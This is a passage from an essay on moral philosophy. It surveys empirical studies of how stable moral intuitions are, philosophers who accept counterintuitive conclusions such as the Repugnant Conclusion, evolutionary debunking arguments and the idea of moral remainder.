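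The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides and on different versions of the case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case. The order effect was no smaller among them. But the little extra thought made people more likely to treat the two cases differently, with only 39% rating them equally, compared with 54% of people without the instructions.

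It is uncertain whether order also changes the principles philosophers accept. In the first study, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the switch case came first and 46% when it came second. The later study found no such effect, with 59% and 62% endorsing it. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, add that order effects need not come from people noticing an inconsistency and reasoning their way out of it. One rival explanation is that the first story draws attention to a causal structure, which readers then carry over to the second.

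### Changes without reasons

People's moral judgments vary even when nobody tries to change them, which complicates all of these studies. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, to judge six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Six to eight days later, the same people judged the dilemmas again with new names for the characters. On average across the dilemmas, 49% of people gave a different rating the second time, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Almost half of the participants never crossed on any of the six.

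A week is long enough to think a problem over, so some of these people might have had good reasons for changing their ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in a third round with 241 of the participants. One would expect changes made for good reasons to last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking did not change their ratings more often. Although 46.5% said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds, only 16.2% said they had changed their minds as a result, and those people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

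The other changes may still have had reasons behind them, because people often misjudge why they changed their minds. Some ratings may also have changed because participants were careless or found the scale hard to use. The study shows how much change to expect when nothing in particular has happened, and this baseline affects how the earlier results should be interpreted.

Random variation cannot explain the transplant experiments, since it would affect both groups equally. The transplant case was also the most stable of the six dilemmas, with only 8% of people reversing their judgment, so Horne and colleagues had set a principle against one of the most stable intuitions they could have chosen. Oktar and colleagues counted movement in any direction as change, so some of their students' changes must have been random. The 0.26 points are the change that remains after using the control group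 to account for this.

The problem is worse for minor intuitions. Someone with only a faint intuition about a case will often answer near the middle of the scale, where a small fluctuation can move her answer from one side to the other. If she denies the intuition once, a researcher can't tell whether reflection has removed it or she would report it again the following week.

### Whether ethicists act on their conclusions

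In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors' moral views with their behaviour. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about matters such as voting, charity, organ donation and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records of behaviour. Ethicists held stricter views on some questions. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But ethicists were about as likely as the other philosophers to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and they did not behave clearly better than both comparison groups on any issue.

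Years of reflection can evidently change what someone says is right without changing what she does. Appetite and convenience would explain her eating a hamburger as well as a rejected moral intuition would, so eating one doesn't show that the intuition still governs her conduct. The island promise is different because Smart expected moral habit to make him keep it.

Arguments do sometimes change behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned students in large philosophy classes to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group.

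### From a semester to a lifetime

The changes in these experiments are mostly small. Rehren and Blunden point out that in the first study of philosophers, reading the pushing case first moved ratings of the switch case by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is a much smaller change than coming to think slavery unjust after thinking it just. They also cite a review by Rehren of experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made reflection harder. Most of these experiments found no significant effect on moral judgment. Almost 80% of the published studies in the review used dilemmas about sacrificing someone, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people reflect on loyalty, animals or distant strangers.

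Small effects could still add up over a lifetime. Rehren and Blunden say this would require people to reason about the same issue fairly often, and each change to last until the next. They know of no study that has followed the same people long enough to check. Six hours is a very short test of whether a change lasts, and Oktar and colleagues took their last measurement when the course ended.

Even if a change lasts, an experiment with a single round of reflection can't show whether more rounds would eliminate the intuition or only keep shrinking it. Suppose the first round reduces an intuition's weight from 10 to 9. If every round removes one point, the intuition is gone after ten rounds. If every round instead removes a tenth of the remaining weight, about 3.5 is left after ten rounds and 0.05 after fifty, which could still decide a choice when almost nothing weighs against it.

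## Philosophers who accept counterintuitive conclusions for the sake of a theory

Some philosophers have defended a single moral theory for decades, far longer than any experiment has lasted, and have said in print which of their intuitions they gave up for it.

A person bites the bullet about a case when she accepts a verdict because her theory implies it, even though the verdict still strikes her as wrong. If it stops striking her as wrong, she has changed her mind about the case. For example, a woman might be shocked that a doctor let a patient die, then see nothing wrong after learning that the patient had refused treatment. She changed her judgment because of a new fact, not a theory. A utilitarian who says that framing an innocent man would never do any good because the truth would come out isn't biting the bullet either, since he denies that his theory recommends framing the man.

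Utilitarians are the philosophers best known for accepting counterintuitive conclusions, but they are not the only ones. Immanuel Kant, the most influential deontologist, argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

### The argument for giving up the intuition

Philosophers more often argue in the other direction, from an intuition to the falsehood of a theory. In *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, Fanselow (2011) examines the usual example, the transplant case. The argument is that utilitarianism is false because it requires a killing that nearly everyone condemns. Fanselow points out that this argument needs a further premise about when a conflict with an intuition refutes a theory. Not every conflict can, because people's intuitions also conflict with each other, so anyone making the argument has to show that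 this one does.

The bullet-biter's argument runs as follows:

1. The theory is better supported than the intuition.
2. The theory and the intuition cannot both be right.
3. When two claims conflict, one should give up the one with less support.
4. So one should give up the intuition.

Someone who trusts the intuition more can reverse the first premise and reject the theory by the same steps. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about that premise.

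One reason to accept a counterintuitive conclusion is that the theory behind it is simple and explains a lot. Utilitarianism, for example, derives its verdicts on lying, theft, promises and punishment from a single principle, and it also gives answers where people have no clear intuition. Another reason is that many confident intuitions have turned out to be prejudices. Around 1785 the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued, in an essay he never published, that the law should not punish sex between men, since it harmed nobody. Most of his contemporaries found the practice abhorrent, so anyone testing his theory against their intuitions would have counted this conclusion against it.

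Ross opposed accepting counterintuitive conclusions for the sake of a theory. In a passage that Eggleston (2010) quotes in *Practical Equilibrium*, Ross says that asking people to give up what they see to be right because of a theory is like asking them to repudiate their experience of beauty because a theory implies that only certain things can be beautiful. He held that the main moral convictions of ordinary people are knowledge, and that theories must be tested against them. Eggleston doesn't go as far, but he agrees that a theory implying that all our intuitions are groundless could not plausibly be considered justified. Utilitarianism itself would be hard to believe without the intuition that suffering is bad.

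A small calculation shows how much the argument relies on its first premise. Suppose that before noticing the conflict, a woman is 80% confident in her theory and 70% confident in an intuition, and treats the two as independent. Once she realises that they can't both be right, her confidence should fall to 55% in the theory and 32% in the intuition. If she takes that 32% chance seriously when she acts, she will keep a promise when she loses nothing by it. Step 4 recommends giving up the intuition altogether, which her evidence doesn't justify.

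If her theory also conflicted with a second independent intuition of the same strength, her confidence in it would fall to 26%, and a third would lower it to 10%. A philosopher who keeps a theory despite many counterexamples therefore needs a reason to think that the intuitions behind them share a fault and so don't count as separate evidence. The history of prejudice might provide one, as might Singer's argument that evolution produced some of our intuitions for reasons unrelated to their truth.

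### Smart on punishing an innocent man

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey argued against utilitarianism with a case in which a small-town sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. In his essay defending utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart accepts that if the facts really were as McCloskey described, the sheriff ought to frame the man.

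Smart recognised that most people would reject this conclusion, and he was inclined to say "so much the worse" for their moral feelings. But he admitted that he was unhappy about it even in his most utilitarian moods. He hoped that such a situation would never be more than a logical possibility. He added that this hope was consistent with his theory, because any injustice causes misery and a utilitarian can accept it only as the lesser evil.

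Smart also admitted that he could say little for the first premise. He conceded that childhood conditioning, which one might cite to dismiss feelings about particular cases, could also explain approval of utilitarianism. He did not think anyone could prove the theory. He recommended it to readers who shared his general benevolence, so he was asking them to trust one attitude over another.

Eggleston notes with surprise that even Ross allowed that it might be right to punish an innocent man if the whole nation would otherwise perish. So Ross and Smart would both do this in a sufficiently terrible case. But Ross would only be overriding the duty not to punish the innocent, whereas Smart's stated theory discarded the intuition behind that duty, though his discomfort shows that he still felt it.

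### The duty to give away most of one's income

The example of the child drowning in a pond comes from a 1972 article by Singer. He argued that if people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. This principle covers a distant child as well as the one in the pond, and it applies again after each donation, because the next donation could save another child. The duty ends only when giving more would require the donor to sacrifice something comparable to what the donation would prevent. A well-off person would have to give away most of what she has well before reaching that point.

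In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger compared two cases to show that intuitions about aid are unreliable. In one, a driver refuses to take a wounded stranger to hospital because the blood would do over $5,000 of damage to his leather seats, and the stranger loses a leg. In the other, someone throws away an appeal from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, although $100 would have prevented the deaths of more than thirty children. Most people condemn the driver severely and think the other person did nothing wrong, even though helping would have cost the driver far more and prevented far less harm. Unger concluded that the lenient judgment does not reflect people's deeper values and that they should give away most of their wealth.

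The conflict in these arguments is partly between intuitions, because a strong intuition about the pond or the wounded stranger supports the demanding principle. Fanselow accordingly treats Singer's argument as an application of reflective equilibrium. Accepting the principle means giving up the intuition that people may keep most of their income once they have done a reasonable amount for others. A critic could keep that intuition by finding a morally relevant difference between the near child and the distant one, by limiting each person's duty to a fair share of the total need, or, at the extreme, by giving up the judgment about the pond.

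### The Repugnant Conclusion

The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the best-known counterintuitive conclusion in population ethics. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) quote his 1984 statement of it. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living.

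Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, directly implies this conclusion. But rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid it. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Huemer derived the same conclusion from assumptions that seem much easier to accept. The following worlds illustrate his argument, on a scale where zero represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

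| World | People and well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 billion | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

Moving from A to A+ makes everyone in A slightly better off and adds people whose lives are worth living, so A+ seems better than A. Z has as many people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing and perfect equality, so Z seems better than A+. Together, these comparisons imply that Z is better than A. Anyone who denies that conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

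Parfit found the conclusion unacceptable and looked for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would avoid it while solving other problems about future people. He admitted that he hadn't found one. Theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion tend to have other unwelcome implications. For example, one could subtract a critical level of 5 from each person's well-being before adding up the total. Each person at 3 then lowers the total by 2, and Z comes out far worse than A. But adding ten people at 3 would lower the total by 20, while adding one person at −10, whose life is full of suffering, would lower it by only 15. The theory therefore implies that it is better to add the suffering person than the ten whose lives are worth living. Several formal proofs, including Yew-Kwang Ng's in 1989 and Gustaf Arrhenius's in 2000, show that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy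 other plausible conditions.

Huemer accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. He offered reasons to distrust the intuition against it. People can't really picture a trillion lives, and they are bad at seeing how many small amounts add up. They may imagine themselves living in each world and selfishly prefer the one with better lives. They may also picture a life barely worth living as bad, when by definition it is good.

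The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because he thought that most people's actual lives are not far above the level of those in Z, the huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who comes to see the lives in Z as like her own may no longer find Z repugnant, and then her intuition about the case has changed. If she is persuaded only that people misjudge large numbers, she may find Z as repugnant as before but stop trusting that reaction, and so accept the conclusion even though it still seems wrong to her.

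Tännsjö was one of the 29 philosophers and economists who signed the 2021 statement by Zuber and colleagues. The signatories agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so they did not treat the intuition against it as decisive. They took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion would still be an advantage.

The signatories had different reasons for agreeing. Some think the conclusion is true, and some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to judge it. Another argument is that such huge populations may never be possible, in which case theories that accept the conclusion and theories that avoid it could agree about every real decision. Some also point out that average utilitarianism, a standard way of avoiding the conclusion, leads to a very similar result when people are added to an existing population. Suppose 100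 people have already lived bad lives, each with a welfare of −10. Adding ten people at 50 would raise the average to about −4.5, while adding 10,000 people at 1 would raise it to about 0.9, so average utilitarianism prefers the 10,000 barely worthwhile lives to the ten excellent ones.

In a 2017 article, Parfit called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because strong arguments cannot be rejected just by calling their conclusions implausible. Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that he might never have signed their statement. After more than thirty years of reflection, he no longer treated the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion as a sufficient argument, but in 2016 he was still proposing ways to avoid that conclusion.

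### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian who taught Singer, thought that people should keep many of the intuitions his theory contradicts. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In daily life, people should follow simple principles they learned when young, and should feel guilty about breaking them. When they have time and are unlikely to deceive themselves, they should think at the "critical" level, using utilitarianism to decide which principles to teach and what to do when those principles conflict.

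Eggleston explains why nearly everyone is better off if people believe that punishing the innocent is never justified, even though utilitarianism implies that this belief is false. If people believed it was sometimes justified, they would live in fear of becoming the next victim, and officials would often misjudge when it did more good than harm. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, likewise thought it might be best for ordinary people to regard common-sense morality as absolute. Singer applies similar reasoning to charity. In 2009 he publicly recommended that most well-off people give about 5% of their income, far less than his argument requires, because he thought a more demanding standard would raise less money.

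Eggleston proposes that a theory can be in harmony with an intuition either by implying it or by approving of people's having it. Opponents of utilitarianism could also use the second way. For example, the deontologist Frances Kamm's principle about when it is permissible to harm people is more than 300 words long, so someone who accepts it might act rightly more often by following a simpler rule, such as the doctrine of double effect.

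Whether the intuition has survived depends on what counts as survival. On Hare's view it keeps its content, the feelings that go with it and most of its influence on behaviour. In that respect it is more secure than an intuition in Ross's theory, which a weightier duty can override at any time, or one of Smart's rules of thumb, which a person may ignore once she is sure of her calculation. But it has lost its authority at the critical level, where only its usefulness matters. If fear and official error disappeared, Hare would have no reason to keep teaching people that punishing the innocent is always wrong.

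Another question is whether one person can hold both views at once. Bernard Williams objected that people with a deep conviction don't experience it as a useful device, and that thinking of it that way tends to weaken it. Hare could reply that people often trust their habits while knowing how they acquired them. For example, a tennis player knows why her coach taught her a certain grip, but she doesn't reconsider it during a rally.

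Even if Hare is right, his view gives people little reason to keep minor intuitions. A society gains a great deal from a firm conviction against punishing the innocent, but almost nothing from one man's feeling that nobody should cut down an old tree. Because his feeling does no harm, the theory might give him no reason either to keep it or to give it up. The theory would support the intuition about the secret island promise only if losing that intuition would weaken the woman's general habit of keeping promises.

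### How common bullet-biting is

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers around the world about their views, and 1,785 of them, 23% of those invited, completed it. According to the results on PhilPeople, a website for the profession, 22% accepted or leaned towards pushing the man off the footbridge, 56% leaned towards or accepted not pushing him, and the rest were undecided or gave another answer. On the switch case, 63% would turn the trolley and 13% would not. Respondents could choose more than one ethical theory, and 32% favoured deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, which focuses on good character.

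Of the 482 consequentialists who took a side on the footbridge case, 252 would not push the man and 230 would. Among the 845 philosophers who rejected consequentialism, 115 would push. Some of the consequentialists who refused may have thought that pushing would have bad effects the story leaves out, or may count killing as a bad consequence in itself. Others may have kept an exception that their theory doesn't explain. Such exceptions seem to be common, since PhilPeople also reports that 690 of the 1,060 philosophers who would turn the trolley would not push the man, though every principle that separates the two cases is controversial.

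The survey did not ask philosophers how the cases felt to them. Pushing may not seem wrong at all to some of the 22%, so the share who accepted this conclusion despite finding it counterintuitive is probably smaller.

The 2009 survey included questions about the switch case and moral theories, but not about the footbridge case. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%, while the share who chose only virtue ethics rose from 16% to 19%. Part of the fall may be due to the 2020 survey making it easier to choose several theories. Support for turning the trolley fell from 75% to 67%, and opposition rose from 6% to 11%. Thomson had also moved toward opposing it. These changes are modest for eleven years, and they don't suggest that longer reflection makes philosophers more willing to accept counterintuitive conclusions.

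The famous examples give a different impression partly because philosophers build careers on surprising theses. Journal editors have little reason to publish an argument that doctors should not kill patients for their organs, but a clever defence of the opposite view may attract replies for decades. Smart, Unger and Huemer are therefore a poor guide to what most philosophers conclude on reflection.

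The published record may instead understate how often philosophers discard minor intuitions. Philosophers write about the intuitions that threaten their theories, and those intuitions are mostly strong and widely shared. A philosopher who drops a faint intuition because it doesn't fit her theory has no objection to answer, and she may not even notice dropping it.

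## Intuitions discarded because of where they come from

Philosophers who accept a counterintuitive conclusion give up an intuition because it conflicts with a theory. People can also discard an intuition that conflicts with nothing else they believe. Suppose the man who feels that nobody should cut down the old tree remembers a story from early childhood in which a tree took revenge on a woodcutter. None of his principles requires him to cut the tree down. But if the story fully explains his feeling, he may conclude that the feeling gives him no reason to spare the tree.

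A debunking argument is an argument that an intuition deserves no trust because of what caused it. When a theory merely outweighs an intuition, the intuition can still decide cases in which little is at stake. But if a debunking argument works, the intuition no longer provides support, so this kind of argument threatens even intuitions we could follow without giving anything up.

### Two premises

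The philosopher Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, breaks the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process does not track the truth about such claims.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A coin flip is the clearest example of a way of forming beliefs that is unaffected by the truth, because the coin would land the same way whether the claim was true or false. Someone who knows they settled a question this way cannot justify keeping the belief.

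The first premise must rule out a better source for the belief. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may later have found good reasons for it, which would then support his belief. Debunking arguments are therefore strongest when people have no further reasons for a belief, as is often the case with moral intuitions. Isolated intuitions are especially vulnerable. If the woman with the fortune learned that her feeling about the promise had an unreliable source, she could still appeal to her beliefs about promises in general, but the man has nothing else to support his intuition about the tree.

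Kahane also stresses that the argument cannot show that a claim is false. Suppose a woman would give a moral claim a 30% chance of being true if she had no intuition about it, and her intuition raises this to 60%. If she learns that she would have had the intuition whether or not the claim was true, she should return to 30%, not to zero. She might still act on the claim when she gives up nothing by doing so. Someone who discards a debunked intuition completely must also think there was no other reason to believe the claim.

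### Why pushing feels worse than throwing a switch

The best-known debunking argument is in Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), which tries to explain why people object to pushing the man off the footbridge but not to turning the trolley. For most of their history, humans and their ancestors lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. They evolved a fast emotional reaction against such violence. The thought of pushing someone triggers it, but the thought of throwing a switch doesn't, because people have been able to kill that way for only a century or two. Singer saw no moral importance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. He concluded that it was pointless to look for a principle that separates the two cases, and that one should push.

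Singer relied on brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene had predicted that dilemmas like the footbridge would produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and that people who approved of pushing would take longer to answer because they had to overcome their first reaction. Singer reported that the results bore out both predictions, and he took the response times as evidence that some people reason their way past the emotion. But Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that a later reanalysis of the same data contradicted the prediction about response times.

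Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, then tried to identify the physical feature that people react to. They proposed "personal force", which is present when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Their experiments tested its effect separately from the effects of touching the victim and standing nearby. Personal force influenced people's judgments, but only when the agent intended the harm. This complicates the debunking argument. People's objection to pushing seems to depend not only on personal force, which hardly anyone would defend as morally relevant, but also on intention, which many philosophers consider relevant under the principle of double effect.

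Berker has doubts about these experiments too. The stories differed in more ways than the researchers meant to test, and participants who didn't accept that the push was certain to save the five were more likely to condemn it. Some of them may have objected to the risk of killing a man for nothing, which is a good utilitarian reason.

People do seem to agree with Singer about force when they consider it in general. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that force influences people's intuitions even though people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. Greene wants moral reflection to take account of such findings, and calls the result a "double-wide reflective equilibrium". Singer was less interested in saving reflective equilibrium. He thought it would be close to vacuous if it allowed people to discard all their ordinary moral beliefs.

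### Whether the argument needs another intuition

Berker's main objection is that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. He first rejects some simple versions of it. An intuition can involve emotion and still be reliable, since emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. The fact that an intuition evolved is no reason to trust it less than utilitarian intuitions, which presumably evolved too.

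A better version of the argument starts from the premise that the objection to pushing depends on morally irrelevant features. But a brain scan can't show that a feature is morally irrelevant. Someone has to judge that it is, and that judgment is itself an intuition. Once a person has made it, she only needs to know which features her verdicts depend on, not which part of the brain produced them.

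Berker accepts that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance. But he denies that this distinction explains what people who reject utilitarianism think about the trolley cases. In an example by Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. The agent can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks he may push it, although he would be killing someone at close range with his own strength. Berker argues that nobody can say whether the feature that separates the cases is morally irrelevant until researchers find out what it is.

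This objection doesn't protect every intuition. The order in which philosophers read two trolley cases affects their verdicts, and nobody thinks the order matters morally, so they have a reason to distrust those verdicts even without neuroscience. In the experiments described earlier, though, order mainly affected the judgment about the switch, which is the one Singer trusts.

### Where the debunking stops

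Kahane objects that debunking arguments are hard to limit to the intuitions they target. Greene found it uncomfortable to say that people may ignore distant children merely because evolution left them unmoved by suffering far away. Kahane replies that a person could remove the discomfort either by caring about all children or by caring about none, since evolution also explains why she cares about those nearby. He compares her to a man who spends his days counting blades of grass in his own backyard. Nothing is special about his backyard, but if counting grass is pointless, he has no reason to start counting all the grass in the world.

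Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have taken the argument much further, Joyce to all moral beliefs and Street to all beliefs about what is valuable. Street uses it to argue against objectivism, the view that some truths about value hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, but she doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

Kahane thinks that Singer's argument also depends on objectivism, because an intuition can miss the truth only if there is a moral truth. A person who believes that her values come from her own deepest concerns could learn exactly how she came to care about old trees and have no reason to stop caring. Debunking is therefore a much greater threat to the minor intuitions of people who think they are discovering moral truths than to those of people who think ethics is about working out what they care about.

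De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, reply to Street by defending universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. They argue that evolution cannot explain this principle, because it would not have favoured impartial concern for strangers. As Crisp (2025) summarises the next step of their reply, the ability to reason helps creatures survive, and a creature that can reason may come to grasp necessary moral truths even if grasping them brings no advantage. Crisp objects that pure egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good, could pass the same test, since evolution would favour creatures that also cared about their relatives.

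Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants the reply but argues that it achieves very little. Universal benevolence requires counting everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. The belief that pain is bad is about the easiest to explain by evolution, because an animal that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had answered that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none is at a disadvantage. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they were all brainwashed, they should stop believing that he is great rather than resume their disagreement.

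Kahane has the stronger argument here, but there may be another response. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue in *Evolution, utilitarianism, and normative uncertainty* that utilitarianism can still guide people's choices if rational decisions take account of uncertainty about values. For example, a person who has lost her justification for believing that pain is bad may still think it more likely to be bad than good, which is reason enough to prevent it. The same reasoning would preserve many minor intuitions. If the man still thinks there is some chance that destroying the old tree would be wrong, and no chance that sparing it would be, he should leave it alone when nobody needs the wood.

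### Huemer's proposal

Michael Huemer, who accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, also thought that debunking could be selective. Kahane quotes his view that sociobiology can help people identify and correct for their biases. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer proposed that people should distrust intuitions that emotion, culture or evolution is likely to have distorted, and should usually prefer abstract, formal ones. One formal intuition is that "better than" is transitive, so anyone who ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. This intuition favours no particular person or act, so bias is unlikely to distort it much.

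Almost no minor intuition would do well on this test, because most are about particular kinds of case. Formal intuitions can't replace them, because they only constrain how a person ranks outcomes. She still needs some substantive intuition to have anything to rank, and that raises Kahane's question about pain again.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

These arguments concern which intuitions people should give up, not which ones they actually do. Even philosophers who accept a debunking argument may still feel the intuition. Crisp once defended the rationality of self-interest and now has doubts about it, partly for debunking reasons. But he thinks people can't make their own philosophical positions stop seeming true and can only stop believing that the appearance is accurate.

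In Jonathan Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding, most people went on condemning a case of harmless incest after their reasons had failed. This suggests that a moral verdict may depend very little on the reasons people give for it. In Singer's retelling of the story Haidt used, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, and it brings them closer. Some participants mentioned inbreeding as a reason, then remembered that the siblings had used contraception.

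Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that participants tended not to believe the siblings' actions were harmless. A person who thinks that sex between siblings usually ends badly has a reason to condemn it, even if an experimenter insists that this case is different. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on the importance of moral norms, very little dumbfounding remained.

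Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people may endorse a reason that played no part in their judgment. They counted a reason only if participants mentioned it themselves before seeing it in a list and, in some studies, also applied it consistently to other cases. Few participants met this standard for harm, and dumbfounding reappeared.

Researchers dispute whether participants in Haidt's experiment had reasons for their verdicts, but most participants kept their verdicts either way. The interviewers challenged only the reasons people gave. They did not tell anyone that the taboo on incest may have spread because it reduced genetic disorders, so the experiment did not test whether people give up an intuition when they learn where it came from.

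### Opinions that shift over decades

Over a longer period, the available reasons seem to matter more. In 2019 Pontus Strimling and colleagues published a model of how public opinion changes and tested it on 44 years of American polls. They predicted that opinion would move towards whichever side of an issue had the better arguments based on harm and fairness, and would move faster when that side's advantage was larger. The polls closely matched these predictions among both conservatives and liberals.

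Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the study covered 74 issues and gives same-sex marriage as an example. Supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity, and the opponents' arguments have lost support over time. A conference abstract by Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues contrasts the dramatic change in opinion on gay rights with American opinion on abortion rights, which has barely changed.

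Some moral arguments persuade more kinds of people than others. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling says that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative.

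A steady advantage of this kind need not eliminate the losing view. Suppose that every year 6% of a position's opponents adopt it and 3% of its supporters abandon it. Support then settles at two thirds of the population, because at that level equal numbers switch in each direction.

Polls also record only what people say about public questions, and a man who now supports same-sex marriage may still feel uneasy at a same-sex wedding. Some of the change in polls comes from younger people who never had the old intuition. Minor intuitions, such as one about a single old tree, may escape this pressure altogether because people don't debate them in public.

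### Features that seem to predict loss

The evidence about which intuitions people lose is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually given people arguments about an issue rather than information about where their intuitions came from. Students in the Princeton philosophy course who came to rely less on intuition were more likely to change their views, but this may not have been because the course debunked their intuitions. The strength of a person's moral conviction also matters. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite several studies in which the more people saw an attitude as a moral one, the less likely they were to change it in response to arguments or group pressure.

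| Feature of the intuition | Evidence | How well it predicts loss |
|---|---|---|
| It rests on disgust or purity | Arguments from purity have lost support in the United States, according to Stockholm University, but this is not a measure of disgust | Moderate support for public positions, little for private feelings |
| It depends on physical force or distance | People tend to call force irrelevant, as Cushman and Greene report, yet only 22% of philosophers favoured pushing the man in 2020 | Weak support |
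| The person cannot state a reason for it | Most of Haidt's participants kept their verdict, but positions with weaker arguments from harm and fairness lost ground over 44 years | No support within an interview, moderate support over decades |
| The person does not see it as a strongly moral matter | Arguments change such attitudes more easily, according to Luttrell and Togans | Good support for attitudes in general, untested for minor intuitions |

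## Regret and obligation left over when a consideration is overridden

In Ross's view, an outweighed duty still counts, unlike a debunked intuition. But a woman who breaks a promise in order to help a stranger acts just as she would have if the promise had never mattered to her. Philosophers have mostly looked for the difference in what follows, when she regrets breaking the promise or tries to make up for it, which they call the moral remainder.

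### Why a losing obligation is unlike a false belief

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicts of obligation with conflicts of belief and of desire. A man who thinks his train leaves at noon, then reads on the timetable that it leaves at one, gives up the first belief because it is false, and he has no reason to regret losing it. But if he wants to move to Lisbon and also to live near his mother, and decides to stay, he hasn't discovered anything wrong with wanting to go. He may regret the life he passed up, and if his mother moved to Portugal, he would happily follow.

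Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in this respect. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at the gym, both at seven o'clock. Only the distance between the two places prevents her from keeping both promises, and she could keep both if she were due at the airport at ten. So if she chooses the gym, that doesn't show she was wrong to think she had an obligation to the friend at the airport.

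Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a consideration from cancelling it. If the friend at the airport calls to say that she has found a lift, she cancels Mary's obligation, and Mary has nothing to regret. If the friend is still waiting at the kerb, the obligation has only been outweighed.

The contrast with belief is less sharp than it seems, because false appearances such as the Müller-Lyer illusion can also persist. A viewer who knows about the illusion ignores it when cutting wood to size, and a feeling that outlasts a decision might likewise be something to disregard. Williams therefore needed to show that the regret is fitting as well as persistent.

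### The argument from regret

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who acts on the weightier of two obligations often regrets not having met the other.
2. Her regret is fitting, and not a sign of confusion.
3. It would not be fitting if the other obligation had lost all its force.
4. So the obligation still had force when she acted against it.

Philosophers often use a stronger version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* illustrates it with a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, the student was torn between joining the Free French to avenge his brother and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. He would feel guilty whichever he chose, and the guilt would be fitting. If guilt is fitting only when someone has done wrong, then he does wrong either way.

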